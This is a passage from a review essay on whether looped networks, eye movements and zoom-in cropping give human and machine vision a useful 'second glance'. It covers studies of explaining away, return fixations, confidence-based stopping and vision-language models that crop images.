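The twelve-layer network had more parameters, however. Kang and colleagues add that looped networks did far better than single-pass ones with the same number of parameters. So whether loops help depends on whether the networks being compared have the same number of parameters or the same depth.

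### Explaining away

Suppose a bag covers part of an ankle boot, giving the visible part a strange outline. A system that ignores the bag has to find an object with that outline. One that has already recognised the bag can attribute the odd edge to it, which makes the boot easier to identify. Kang and colleagues call this explaining away, a term from probability theory for cases where one cause of an observation makes other causes less necessary.

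It matters here because it would be a second glance with a specific purpose. The result of a first step, "there is a bag in front", would change how the network processes the rest of the image.

The researchers trained some networks to name only the hidden item, and others to name the item in front at one step and the hidden one at the next. Nearly all the looped networks recognised the hidden item better when they had to name the front one first. Single-pass networks, which gave both answers at once, did slightly worse on the hidden item when they had to name both.

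More practice with labels might have produced the same benefit, so Kang and colleagues also tested the reverse order. Naming the hidden item first did not help networks recognise the front one, which was fully visible. Looped networks that named the front item first also recognised the hidden one better than otherwise identical networks that named the front item second.

In another experiment, researchers interfered with the loop directly. They let a network process a picture for one step, then replaced its internal state with the one it produced for a picture of the same hidden item under a different front item. The new state carried the wrong information about the front item. The network's accuracy on the hidden item dropped, most when the swap affected the lower layers, while a similar swap hardly changed its accuracy on the front item. So the loops carried information about the front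 item, and the network used it to identify the hidden one.

The effect also appeared in CORnet-R, a looped network modelled on the ventral stream, when it was tested on realistic images of three-dimensional objects in rooms. The network identified the hidden object more accurately when it named the front one first, but this advantage shrank as the number of steps grew.

The paper's results don't quite support its summary, which presents explaining away as arising in recurrent but not feedforward networks. In a later experiment, Kang and colleagues changed three single-pass designs so that they classified the front item at an intermediate layer and the hidden item at a later one. All three recognised the hidden item better in this order than in the reverse order, even when the hidden item was classified at the same depth in both.

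The order in which a network identifies the items seems to be what matters. If training makes it identify the front item early, later layers or later steps of a loop can use that information. A loop makes this order easier to arrange. None of the networks developed this order without being trained to, since the training task specified which item to name first.

### A preview of the object in front

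People might explain away objects too. Kang and colleagues couldn't test this by asking participants to ignore the front item, because participants might process it anyway. Instead, the researchers gave them a head start on processing it.

Participants saw a single object for half a second. After a gap of 25 or 50 milliseconds, they saw two overlapping objects for 400 milliseconds, then chose which of two items had been hidden. The single object was the one about to appear in front in some trials and an unrelated object in the others. If people explain away the front object, seeing it in advance should help.

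They were right 76.5 per cent of the time after a preview of the front object and 72.5 per cent after an unrelated one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They also answered about 40 milliseconds faster after seeing the front object. The gain in accuracy held whether the front object hid a larger or smaller part of the other.

Ordinary priming, in which seeing something makes it easier to recognise again, doesn't obviously explain this, because a bias towards the previewed object would have pushed people towards the wrong item. But every trial had a preview, so the experiment can't show whether the right preview helped or the unrelated one interfered, for example by leaving a third object in mind. Only 41 of the 182 people who started passed the quality checks, which is a heavy loss even for an online study. The experimenter also supplied the first look, so the result suggests that people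 can use knowledge of the front object but doesn't show that they gain it through feedback while looking at a single picture.

### Rebuilding the hidden object

Kang and colleagues also built a network that explicitly explains away objects. It receives the crowded picture and a separate picture of the front object. It guesses what the hidden object is, generates an image of that guess, and feeds both back in to improve the next guess, for five rounds.

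Classifiers trained only on uncovered clothes lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on covered clothes. On the rebuilt images, they did almost as well as classifiers trained on covered clothes from the start. Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds, but in some cases the network began with the wrong kind of garment and corrected it later.

A version that received no separate picture of the front item gave broadly similar results. The method depended on the hidden item keeping its usual position and angle. When the researchers rotated and shifted that item as well, they needed additional networks to undo the change. Training an ordinary classifier on covered clothes was simpler and worked about equally well.

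### Fifteen networks against 218 people

The evidence above does not show whether loops make a network's vision more like human vision. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (2025) tested 15 networks and 231 people on the same task, and kept the data from the 218 people who scored at least 70 per cent.

The pictures showed objects from eight categories, including cats, buses and bananas, made hard to recognise in 16 ways. Some had black blobs over the object or holes cut out of it, some showed it only through a few openings, some had a cluttered background, and others had part of their fine or coarse structure scrambled. People saw each picture for 50 milliseconds, followed by a mask on half the trials. The mask reduced accuracy on the harder kinds of picture but not significantly on the easier ones, much as Rajaei and colleagues had found with covered objects.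 People therefore seem to use recurrence for pictures like these.

Nine of the networks had loops and ran for five steps. The other six were single-pass, and two of those were simple networks made deeper so that each had about as many parameters as a related network with loops. The networks ranged in size from about 4.5 million to 110 million parameters.

Larger networks were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69 between size and accuracy. Once the researchers controlled for size, having loops made no significant difference. Size correlated more strongly with accuracy on the hard pictures (0.75) than on the easy ones (0.55), so loops did not become more useful as the task got harder. VGG16, a large single-pass design from before 2018, was the most accurate network. No type of loop did especially well on a particular type of picture, not even lateral loops in the first layer on cluttered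 backgrounds, where studies of the brain would suggest an advantage.

Larger networks also agreed better with people on which kinds of picture were hard. The result was the same for trials with and without a mask, although looped networks should have matched people better when no mask interrupted people's recurrent processing.

Accuracy does not distinguish a person who mistakes a half-hidden bird for a cat from a network that mistakes it for a banana, so the researchers also counted how often people and networks mistook each category for each of the others. Among the looped networks, larger ones matched people's confusions less closely, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and match. The single-pass networks showed no such trend.

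That correlation rests on nine networks, several of them close variants. The human pattern was also noisy, since two random halves of the participants' data correlated at only 0.52. This evidence is too weak to conclude that loops make mistakes less human, but it does give good reason to doubt that adding loops of the usual kind makes them more human.

Of the two large comparisons, Kang and colleagues found that depth mattered and parameter count hardly did, while the 2025 study found that parameter count mattered. These findings may be compatible, because size and depth were hard to separate in the 2025 study. Its looped networks all ran for five steps, and its deeper controls gained parameters and layers together, so the results would look much the same if depth were the real cause. Kang and colleagues separated the two by varying the number of steps while keeping the parameters the same.

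### Depth and the background

The suspected problem in the elephant study was interference between objects rather than missing parts. If only a second pass could prevent this interference, adding depth to a single-pass network shouldn't help.

Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020), in *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, found that enough depth lets a single-pass network separate objects from their backgrounds. They cut out objects of 27 kinds and placed each on a white background, in a scene where it belonged, or in one where it didn't. They tested seven single-pass networks on these pictures. The networks had 6 to 152 layers and were otherwise as alike as possible.

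All the networks did worse when the object didn't belong in the scene, and the drop in performance was largest in the shallowest ones. The six-layer network did better with a suitable scene behind the object than with a blank background, so it was partly recognising the scene. The type of background, and whether there was one at all, made much less difference to the deepest networks.

Two further tests supported the same conclusion. When Seijdel and colleagues added noise to an unsuitable background, accuracy went up, which suggests that the background had been interfering. They also slid a grey patch across the picture to measure how much each region contributed to the right answer. Background regions contributed less in deeper networks.

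They also trained networks from scratch on images of animals, either cut out or in their original scenes. Networks of 6 and 10 layers learned faster from the cut-outs. Networks of 18 and 34 layers took about as long to reach their final accuracy either way, so they were apparently learning to separate the animal from its surroundings without a built-in step for doing so.

People in the study, who saw each picture for 32 milliseconds followed by a mask, also did worse when the object didn't suit the scene. Seijdel and colleagues note that the background affects people much less without a mask. In this respect, people resemble shallow networks when they get only a brief first look and deep networks when they have more time. This fits the idea that people's extra processing reduces interference and that extra layers can do the same job.

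The results changed from a shallow single-pass CORnet network to a looped one in the same way as they did from 6 layers to 18. But the looped network was also deeper and had more parameters, so the loops may not have caused the change.

The deeper networks were more accurate overall, which on its own would narrow the gaps between backgrounds. Their task was easier than detecting every object in a crowded room, because the objects were large and centred and an answer counted as correct if the right category was among the network's top five. The recent detectors that Zlotnikov and colleagues tested still missed far more objects on unfamiliar backgrounds, so even if depth reduces the influence of the surroundings, it has not removed it.

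### What loops still have to offer

The evidence is against the broad claim that recognising difficult images requires loops. A single-pass network with enough layers and suitable training comes close to or beats the best looped network on half-hidden clothes, centred household objects and scrambled photographs. Looped networks did better in early comparisons largely because the single-pass networks were shallow.

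Networks with loops still reach a given accuracy with fewer parameters. They may also learn some tasks from fewer examples, especially tasks that repeat one operation across an image. But they are often hard to train. Kang and colleagues tried many patterns of top-down connection, found that many trained badly, and reported only the four that could compete. Tsotsos's selective tuning theory relies on top-down connections, so the kind of loop closest to it is also the one these comparisons have tested least well.

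All the networks were small by current standards, and their training was limited. Kang and colleagues' main experiment used four kinds of clothing. In the 2025 comparison, nearly all the networks trained for 25 passes through ImageNet and then on 32,000 ordinary pictures of the eight categories, with none of the 16 manipulations. The researchers suggest that training on difficult pictures might reveal differences between kinds of loop. None of these studies tested loops at the scale of the vision-language models that can go back and enlarge part of an image.

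These studies also fixed the number of steps in advance. Spoerer and colleagues used four steps for every picture, and the 2025 study used five. Kang and colleagues trained separate networks for two, five and ten steps. A fully visible banana got as much processing as one that was 80 per cent hidden, so none of these comparisons measured what a network gains by taking longer over the pictures that need it.

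## How do people and networks decide when and where to look again?

When a network runs for five steps on every picture, no decision is needed about whether the fifth step is worthwhile. The viewer in the 2018 thought experiment, however, has to decide whether to look again and where. If the viewer gets either decision wrong, the quality of the extra processing doesn't matter.

Eye movements are the best record of these decisions in people, because they show where somebody looked, when, and for how long.

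### An octopus in a farmyard

If people notice when a scene doesn't make sense, an object that doesn't belong should affect where they look. In 1978, Geoffrey Loftus and Norman Mackworth tested this with line drawings, such as a farmyard with either a tractor or an octopus in it. Viewers looked at the misplaced objects sooner, more often and for longer, as Pedziwiatr, Kümmerer and colleagues recount in *Semantic object-scene inconsistencies affect eye movements* (2022).

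Later studies mostly agree that people look longer at objects that are inconsistent with a scene, a finding that Williams and Castelhano (2019) call well established in *The Changing Landscape*. Researchers still dispute whether people also look at these objects sooner. In one experiment that Williams and Castelhano review, a computer printer on a kitchen stove did not attract people's first fixations. In another, where people had to detect a change in the picture, they tended to find inconsistent objects faster.

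If people can spot the octopus from the corner of their eye, they can work out where to look from a first pass over the whole scene. If they can't, its oddity doesn't attract their eyes but holds them once ordinary scanning brings them to it. *To Grasp the World at a Glance* calls this second possibility the attention disengagement hypothesis.

*Extrafoveal attentional capture by object semantics* (Nuthmann, de Groot and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons why the experiments disagree. A misplaced object may also stand out because of its colour or contrast. Clutter makes objects harder to identify away from the centre of gaze, and the 1978 drawings had little of it. People searching for something look first where they expect to find it, which can lead them away from a misplaced object.

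Pedziwiatr and colleagues used photographs of 36 indoor scenes. Each scene had two versions that differed in one object, such as a hairbrush or a shoe on a bathroom sink. The researchers matched the objects for basic visual properties. Twenty people looked freely at each scene for seven seconds. They looked more at the objects that didn't belong and reached them about one fixation sooner, after an average of 5.03 fixations compared with 5.97 for the ordinary objects. The counts varied widely around both averages.

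People may detect an oddity when it is close to where they are looking but not when it is far away, which would reconcile the findings. According to *The role of event understanding in guiding attentional selection in real-world scenes*, viewers can detect an unexpected object during the last fixation before they look at it. *Extra-foveal Processing of Object Semantics Guides Early Overt Attention During Visual Search* cites recordings in which brain activity already differed during that fixation.

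Where people look also depends on their goal. Nuthmann and colleagues analysed three experiments in which people heard a word, such as "banana", and searched for that object among pictures on a plain background. On the key trials, the pictures included no banana, but they did include a monkey, which is related in meaning, and unrelated objects such as a hat. People looked at the monkey sooner than at the unrelated objects, and this effect was present in their first eye movement. It disappeared when they only had to remember the word while searching for something else. An object's meaning can therefore guide the eyes before people look directly at it, but in these experiments it did so only when it was relevant to the search.

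Researchers also disagree about whether people look longer at an object that doesn't belong because it is harder to recognise or because it is more informative. Pedziwiatr and colleagues asked people to rate how meaningful small regions of the study's scenes were, and regions with misplaced objects scored slightly lower. This is only weak evidence against the idea that misplaced objects are more informative. The instructions defined "meaningful" as informative or recognisable, so an informative object could still get a lower rating if it was harder to recognise.

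### Going back to the same place

A return fixation, in which the eyes go back to a point they have already visited, seems more like a double take than a long first look does. *Look Twice* (Zhang, Armendariz and colleagues, 2021) counted return fixations in eight experiments with people and monkeys, defining them as fixations that landed within one degree of an earlier one.

| Task | Return fixations (% of all fixations) |
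|---|---|
| People searching among separate objects | 11.8 |
| People searching natural scenes | 18.8 |
| People searching "Where's Waldo?" pictures | 15.6 |
| People looking freely at the same natural scenes | 9.9 |
| Monkeys looking freely (two experiments) | 20.7 and 7.8 |
| People cooking from a recipe | 30.3 |
| People searching a home for everyday items | 8.1 |

People looked back at places they had already viewed more often than random eye movements with similar jump sizes would produce. They often went back after a single fixation elsewhere, and the return usually lasted about 50 milliseconds longer than the first visit. They made nearly twice as many returns when they searched natural scenes as when they looked at them freely.

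Some of these returns corrected a mistake. In two of the search tasks, people had to click on the target when they found it. Sometimes they looked straight at it, moved on, and clicked only after coming back, apparently because they hadn't identified it the first time. They also went back to places that didn't contain the target. When other people judged which places looked more like the target, they chose these over places that nobody revisited about 56 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

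However, a return doesn't have to mean that anyone was confused. Zhang and colleagues built a model that also makes return fixations. At each step *t*, it combines four maps of the image:

$$M_{f,t} = M_{\text{sim}} + M_{\text{sal}} + w_{\text{sac}}M_{\text{sac},t} + w_{\text{mem}}M_{\text{mem},t}$$

The first map scores each place on its similarity to the target, as computed by VGG-16, a single-pass network. The next scores salience, or how much a place stands out. Another favours jumps of the sizes that people and monkeys usually make, and the memory map discourages the model from revisiting recent locations. The *w* terms are fixed weights. The model next fixates the place with the highest total.

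The model's memory fades with time, so it can return to an attractive place after a few steps. When the researchers removed the memory map, returns became much more common. If the memory never faded, the model would make no returns. In the full model, return fixations made up 5.5 per cent of fixations in the human free-viewing task and 25.3 per cent in the search of natural scenes. The model reproduced the difference between the tasks but exaggerated it.

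This model doesn't represent whether the first look left something unresolved. It returns to a place because the place is interesting and the model's memory of the earlier visit has faded. It also doesn't include fixation durations, so it can't explain why second looks last longer.

People may also look back to avoid the effort of remembering. In *Detection, Inspection, Return*, Linka and de Haas (2026) cite evidence that people usually prefer looking again to relying on working memory, and that looking again at objects helps people recognize them later. In their own data, from 101 people who viewed 700 scenes for three seconds each, returns to objects became steadily more common from half a second after a scene appeared. People given only two seconds per scene made slightly more returns, although the researchers had expected them to explore more and return less. They saved time by looking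 less at further details of the object they were already viewing.

People in this study were especially likely to look back at emotional faces, although the emotion didn't affect whether they looked at a face in the first place. In this case, what people saw on the first look did seem to guide the second.

### How long do people need?

Another way to study the decision is to measure how long people need to see an image to recognise it. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo and colleagues (2023) showed people photographs for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds and asked them to name the object. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest exposure people need to do this. Images that people recognise after a brief flash accounted for nearly 90 per cent of vision models' performance on standard benchmarks. On images that need longer viewing, people who had enough time stayed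 accurate, while the models' accuracy fell steeply, with vision-language models performing best among them.

The models do worst where people benefit most from extra time, as the second-glance hypothesis predicts. This pattern doesn't identify the cause, because an image that takes people a long time may also show an unusual object or an odd viewpoint that is rare in training data. The extra time might also allow for recurrent processing, a shift of attention or a new fixation.

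The experimenter decided how long people looked here, but other studies let the viewer decide. *How hard can it be?* (2017) timed how long people took to say whether a given kind of object was present in each of 11,540 photographs, and used that time as a measure of difficulty. In *Predicting Reaction Time to Comprehend Scenes with Foveated Scene Understanding Maps* (2025), people explored 277 scenes and pressed the space bar as soon as they felt they had understood each one. This last measure is the closest to a decision to stop looking, although people can feel they have understood a scene when they have missed something.

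### Looking without seeing

In *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*, Eckstein and colleagues (2017) asked people to search scenes for objects such as a toothbrush, some of them far too large for their surroundings. People often missed the giant objects, even though these were easier to see, and sometimes even after looking directly at them. Object detectors of the time did not have this problem.

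Those detectors made the opposite mistake, accepting things that had the shape of the target but were the wrong size. Eckstein and colleagues argue that people miss giant targets because they ignore anything of an implausible size, a strategy that usually helps. Unlike the elephant study, this experiment shows people failing on an edited scene that a machine gets right.

A related failure is inattentional blindness, in which people don't notice something in plain view because they are attending to something else. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999), viewers counted basketball passes in a video, and about half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) ran a similar experiment with 24 radiologists, who searched lung scans for nodules. Twenty of them missed a picture of a gorilla many times larger than a nodule, and eye tracking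 showed that most of those twenty had looked right at it.

The radiologists had already looked in the right place, so more eye movements alone would not have helped them. They needed some sign that what they had seen required a second look. People can therefore only sometimes tell when a scene is confusing. A task or a strong expectation can stop them from noticing that anything is wrong.

### Networks that choose where to look

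A standard network gives more weight to some parts of an image than to others, but it doesn't choose where to look. *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues, 2021) compared where 45 people looked with maps of the regions that contributed to the labels of three single-pass networks. A network whose receptive fields grew as they do in the ventral stream matched people better than a standard design. Both still processed every pixel, and software identified afterwards which regions had contributed to the label.

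Mnih and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, built an influential network that does choose. It never receives the whole image at full resolution. It takes a series of glimpses:

1. **Sample.** The network cuts several square patches from the image, all centred on one point, each larger than the last. It shrinks them to the same number of pixels, so the centre is sharp and the surroundings are blurred, much as in the eye.
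2. **Encode.** A small network turns the patches and their location into a vector *g*.
3. **Remember.** A recurrent layer combines this vector with its previous state, *h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *g*ₜ), so its state summarises all the glimpses so far.
4. **Choose.** From that state, the network calculates where to take the next glimpse. Some randomness lets it try out different places.
5. **Answer.** After a fixed number of glimpses, it outputs a label.

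Every glimpse after the first is a second glance, because earlier processing determines its location. The amount of computation does not grow with image size, because three patches of 12 by 12 pixels contain 432 values whether the image has 10,000 pixels or a million.

Nobody tells the network where to look, so it has to learn from whether its final label was right. Ordinary training adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the error, but this doesn't work for a jump to a randomly sampled location. Mnih and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely if they lead to a reward. The change to the weights θ follows

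$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(l_t \mid h_t)\,(R - b)$$

where π is the probability of choosing location *l*ₜ given the current state. The reward *R* is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, and *b* is the reward the network would normally expect. If it is usually right 70 per cent of the time, a correct label makes the choices that led to it more likely, with a strength of 0.3, and a wrong label makes them less likely, with a strength of 0.7.

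The glimpse network did better than a convolutional network on handwritten digits surrounded by clutter, because it could learn to avoid most of the clutter. However, digits are much simpler than living rooms, and although the network chose where to look, it could not decide when to stop because the number of glimpses was fixed.

*Emulating Human-Like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaptiveNN, a network that decides both when and where to look again. It starts with a coarse view of the whole image, then examines selected regions in detail until it estimates that it has enough information. The researchers tested it on 17 benchmarks, including photographs, driving scenes and medical images, and report that it needed up to 28 times less computation than conventional models without losing accuracy. That figure measures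 efficiency, and a network that saves computation by skipping empty background can still misread an unexpected object.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

A network that stops once it is sure enough needs a measure of its uncertainty, such as entropy. If its outputs are probabilities *p*ᵢ for the possible labels, their entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

in units called nats. Entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability and highest when every label is equally likely, which for three labels gives 1.10. Suppose a recurrent network has to choose between elephant, chair and couch, and stops once the entropy drops below 0.5.

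| Picture of an elephant | Elephant | Chair | Couch | Entropy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First picture, early step | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.08 | Continue |
| First picture, later step | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.39 | Stop |
| Second picture, early step | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.23 | Stop |

For the top row, the three terms round to 0.37, 0.37 and 0.35, and their unrounded values add up to about 1.08. The network keeps going and settles on the right label a few steps later. With the second picture, it stops almost at once and reports a chair. A stricter threshold of 0.2 would make it continue with the second picture, but it would also keep it running on the first after it had found the right answer.

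In *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy in biological vision* (2020), Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues tested their self-stopping network on photographs. A stricter stopping threshold made the network slower and more accurate. At the same average amount of computation, it was about as accurate as the single-pass networks they compared it with, so variable stopping made it flexible without making its computation more efficient. With a strict threshold, it could run longer and be more accurate than single-pass networks with the same number of parameters.

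The number of steps the network took on each image also predicted people's response times to that image better than several single-pass models did. This suggests that people, like the network, collect evidence until they have enough.

In *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2023) let a recurrent network run for a fixed number of steps and added up its uncertainty over all of them. For example, uncertainties of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 total 1.4, while 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 total 2.5. The higher total predicts that people will take longer. Across four tasks, including deciding whether two dots lie on the same object and sorting scenes into categories, people tended to be slower in conditions with higher totals. The researchers had trained the networks to do the tasks, not to match the reaction times.

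These results make it plausible that uncertainty predicts how long people take to respond. But a network can match human reaction times on average and still stop too early on the images it gets badly wrong.

### When a network is confidently wrong

The number of confident mistakes that such a rule misses depends partly on the network's calibration. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 80 per cent of the images to which it gives 80 per cent confidence. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo and colleagues (2017) found that the networks of the time were usually overconfident. Dividing a network's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities corrected much of the overconfidence. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer and colleagues (2021) found that newer designs, including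 vision transformers, were considerably better calibrated.

A network that re-examines only the images it is uncertain about will miss some errors, even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose it labels 1,000 images, 800 with 95 per cent confidence and 200 with 60 per cent. If it is perfectly calibrated, it gets 40 of the first group and 80 of the second wrong, so re-examining the second group could correct at most 80 of the 120 errors. If it is overconfident and gets 15 per cent of the first group wrong, it misses 120 errors in that group instead of 40.

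A network that is well calibrated on ordinary photographs also may not be well calibrated on strange ones, such as a living room with an elephant in it. Ovadia and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found that calibration got worse as the test images became less like the training images. No confidence rule could catch the objects for which Zlotnikov and colleagues' detectors produced no candidate box.

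### Cropping only when in doubt

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LookWise*, applied a confidence rule to vision-language models without retraining them. The model first answers a question from the whole image. The software then averages the probabilities that the model gave to the words or word fragments in its answer:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t)$$

If *C* reaches a threshold, the software keeps the model's answer. Otherwise, it gives the model a closer view of part of the image. The model first names the physical object that the question is about, such as "red sign". The software then asks the model where that object is and records how much attention the model gives to each part of the image. The software slides windows of eight sizes over this attention map, chooses the one that stands out most from its surroundings, and crops that region from the original picture. The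 model then answers again using both the whole image and the crop.

The table shows results for a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A-OKVQA tests general knowledge about pictures, and V\*-Bench asks about tiny details in large ones.

| | A-OKVQA | V\*-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no crops (%) | 71.44 | 75.90 |
| Correct, always crops (%) | 71.96 | 85.86 |
| Correct, crops only when unsure (%) | 73.10 | 86.38 |
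| Questions that led to a crop when unsure (%) | 32.4 | 77.5 |

On A-OKVQA, the rule cut the running time by more than half and slightly improved accuracy. Some crops do harm, as in one example where the model correctly answered that a street scene prohibited speeding, then changed its answer to "slow down" after seeing a crop of a sign reading "SLOW DOWN". On V\*-Bench, the running time rose from 64 to 78 minutes, probably because most questions needed a second answer anyway. The gain in accuracy over always cropping was equivalent to only one of the benchmark's 191 questions.

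The A-OKVQA result comes from a threshold of 0.734, the best one Shen and colleagues derived for that benchmark. With a fixed threshold of 0.96, accuracy was 72.23 per cent, only a little better than always cropping.

Choosing the right place to crop made more difference. When the software placed the crop using attention from the whole question, the model's accuracy on V\*-Bench was 75.90 per cent, the same as with no crop. Using attention from the named object instead raised accuracy by ten percentage points.

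Shen and colleagues conclude that a model's confidence indicates when it needs to look more carefully. They compared questions where a crop raised the model's confidence with questions where it didn't, and found that confidence had started lower in the first group. But confidence that starts at 99 per cent has almost no room to rise, so some of this difference would appear even if confidence were unrelated to the need for a closer look. The comparison also leaves out whether the answers were right.

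The results on HR-Bench 8K, a test with very large images, give some indirect evidence that the model makes confident mistakes. It got 70 per cent right when it cropped every image, and 68.25 per cent when it cropped only if its confidence was below 0.80. So on at least 1.75 per cent of the questions, its confidence was 0.80 or more in a wrong answer that cropping would have corrected.

Averaging can also hide uncertainty about a single word. If an answer has ten words, nine with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.40, the average is 0.93. The model would keep that answer at a threshold of 0.734, even if the uncertain word was the name of the object.

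LookWise also takes its target from the question, so a question about the sign can lead to a closer look at the sign. If someone asks about the couch and the model answers confidently, the software doesn't crop the image. If the model's confidence is low, the software searches for the couch. It doesn't search for an elephant in either case, because the question doesn't mention one.

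## What do vision-language models gain by looking at an image again?

LookWise relies on outside software to decide when and where to crop, but some commercial models now make both decisions themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which could crop, enlarge and rotate a picture while working on an answer. In January 2026, Google announced a similar feature, Agentic Vision, for its Gemini 3 Flash model.

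Suppose someone gives such a model a large photograph of a living room and asks what is printed on a mug. Before the first pass, software shrinks the photograph to limit the number of visual tokens. If that leaves 17 times fewer pixels, each side is about four times shorter, and a mug 100 pixels wide shrinks to about 24. In a model whose tokens each cover 28 by 28 pixels, the whole mug could fit inside one token. The model then outputs coordinates or a few lines of code to get an enlarged crop of the mug from the original photograph. The tokens from the crop join those from the first pass, and the model either answers or crops again.

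In *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash*, Doshi (2026) writes that models typically process the world in "a single, static glance" and must guess at any detail they miss, which is close to the 2018 complaint about vision networks. Gemini 3 Flash looks again by writing Python code. To count the fingers on a hand, for example, it draws a numbered box around each one, then inspects the marked picture. It zooms in without being asked, but at the time of the announcement it needed a prompt to rotate an image. When the model launched in December 2025, *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you* (Kilpatrick, 2025) already mentioned using code to zoom and count.

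According to Doshi, running code improves quality by 5 to 10 per cent on most vision benchmarks. This is Google's own figure, and it covers more than second looks, because the code can also do arithmetic on numbers the model read from a table. The figure also doesn't show why a closer look helps.

### What a zoom changes

Cropping an image removes the object's surroundings, runs the encoder again, and spreads the object over more tokens, all at once. It may also supply detail that was missing from the first pass. Researchers have credited each of these changes with the improvement, usually based on average scores, which can't show which change the model needed to answer a particular question.

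Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, separated these effects question by question. They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3. The questions came from V\*-Bench (191 questions), ZoomBench (844 questions about fine details) and TextVQA (a random 1,000 questions about writing in photographs). The researchers shrank the images by different amounts before the first pass. For the two Qwen models, this ranged from 17 times fewer pixels to no shrinking.

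They then collected the failures that a zoom fixes. The model had to answer wrongly after the first pass, but correctly once it also received a crop of the right region from the original image. A crop of a random region of the same size must not have worked too. To exclude lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, the right option also had to be more probable than all the others together:

$$\log p(\text{right option}) - \log \sum_{\text{other options}} p > 0$$

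If the right option has a probability of 0.45 and the wrong ones have 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, the model picks the right option. This doesn't count as a fix, though, because the wrong options' probabilities add up to 0.55.

This left 2,753 failures. The three benchmarks supplied 2,035 questions, so many of them appear more than once, each time with a different model or amount of shrinking.

For each failure, Ge and colleagues kept the first pass the same and tried four remedies, from cheapest to most expensive:

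1. Reuse the tokens that the first pass produced for the region, either by giving them to the model a second time or by removing all the others. The encoder does not run again.
2. Isolate the region, by covering everything around it with a plain colour or by cropping it without enlarging it, and run the encoder again.
3. Enlarge the region from the shrunken image, so that the encoder spreads the same pixels over more tokens.
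4. Take the crop from the original image, which can add new pixels.

They assigned each failure to the remedy that fixed it with the least computation, counting a remedy only if the same operation on a random region did not fix the failure. They could do this only for the 2,202 failures where the first pass had lost at least half the pixels, because the third and fourth remedies are nearly the same when fewer pixels are lost.

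### Most failures did not need new pixels

On V\*-Bench images with 17 times fewer pixels, the region typically covered just 4 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL's first pass. The third remedy made the region eight times wider and taller, so that it covered 256 tokens. The enlargement added no information, because software can only fill in values between existing pixels.

Even so, enlarging the pixels the model had already received fixed 47 to 73 per cent of the failures at this level of shrinking, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for enlarging a random region. In one case, the pixels Qwen2.5-VL received showed a purple bag, but the model identified the colour only after software enlarged them. In another, it mistook a spider on a sail for a bird until it received a crop from the original image.

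The table groups Qwen2.5-VL's failures by the least demanding remedy that fixed them, as a percentage of the failures in each column. The figures for enlarging are lower than those above because they exclude failures that a less demanding remedy also fixed.

| Cheapest remedy | V\*, 17× fewer pixels | V\*, 4× | ZoomBench, 17× | ZoomBench, 4× | TextVQA, 18× | TextVQA, 4× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
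| Reuse tokens | 9 | 21 | 9 | 19 | 6 | 22 |
| Isolate the region | 17 | 17 | 14 | 28 | 9 | 17 |
| Enlarge seen pixels | 45 | 40 | 40 | 29 | 33 | 37 |
| Add new pixels | 28 | 21 | 38 | 24 | 51 | 24 |
| Number of failures | 75 | 42 | 128 | 127 | 237 | 89 |

When images were shrunk the most, 23 per cent of the failures on V\*-Bench, 41 per cent on ZoomBench and 50 per cent on TextVQA needed new pixels, averaged over the models. When images kept a quarter of their pixels, the shares fell to 12, 23 and 23 per cent. This drop could have arisen because different questions fail at different levels, so Ge and colleagues also followed 304 cases in which a zoom fixed the same model's answer to the same question at both levels. Among these cases, the share that needed new pixels fell from 45 to 16 per cent. Earlier studies disagreed about whether zooming supplies missing detail or removes distractions,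 and these results suggest that the answer depends on how much the first pass shrank the image.

The classification barely depended on which random region served as the control. When the researchers drew a second set of random regions, 95 per cent of the failures on V\*-Bench and ZoomBench and 99 per cent of those on TextVQA kept the same remedy. Another control provides little evidence because it compared two crops with nearly identical pixels. One was cropped from the original image and shrunk to the size that the region had in the first pass, and the other was cropped from the shrunken image. The two fixed almost the same failures, as would be expected.

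On V\*-Bench and ZoomBench, the models got most of the benefit only when the region was enlarged to 6 to 12 times its first-pass width and height, which takes 36 to 144 times as many tokens. For text, about 4 times was enough, and enlarging it further made the results worse. Crops from the original image also worked better when software enlarged them beyond their original size, although this added no visual detail.

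Ge and colleagues counted a failure as fixable if any enlargement worked. By this measure, 68 to 94 per cent of the failures at the strongest shrinking could be fixed without new pixels. However, trying up to 11 sizes gives a model more chances to be right by luck. When a random region was enlarged, at least one size worked for 2 to 14 per cent of failures.

### Is it the second look or the extra tokens?

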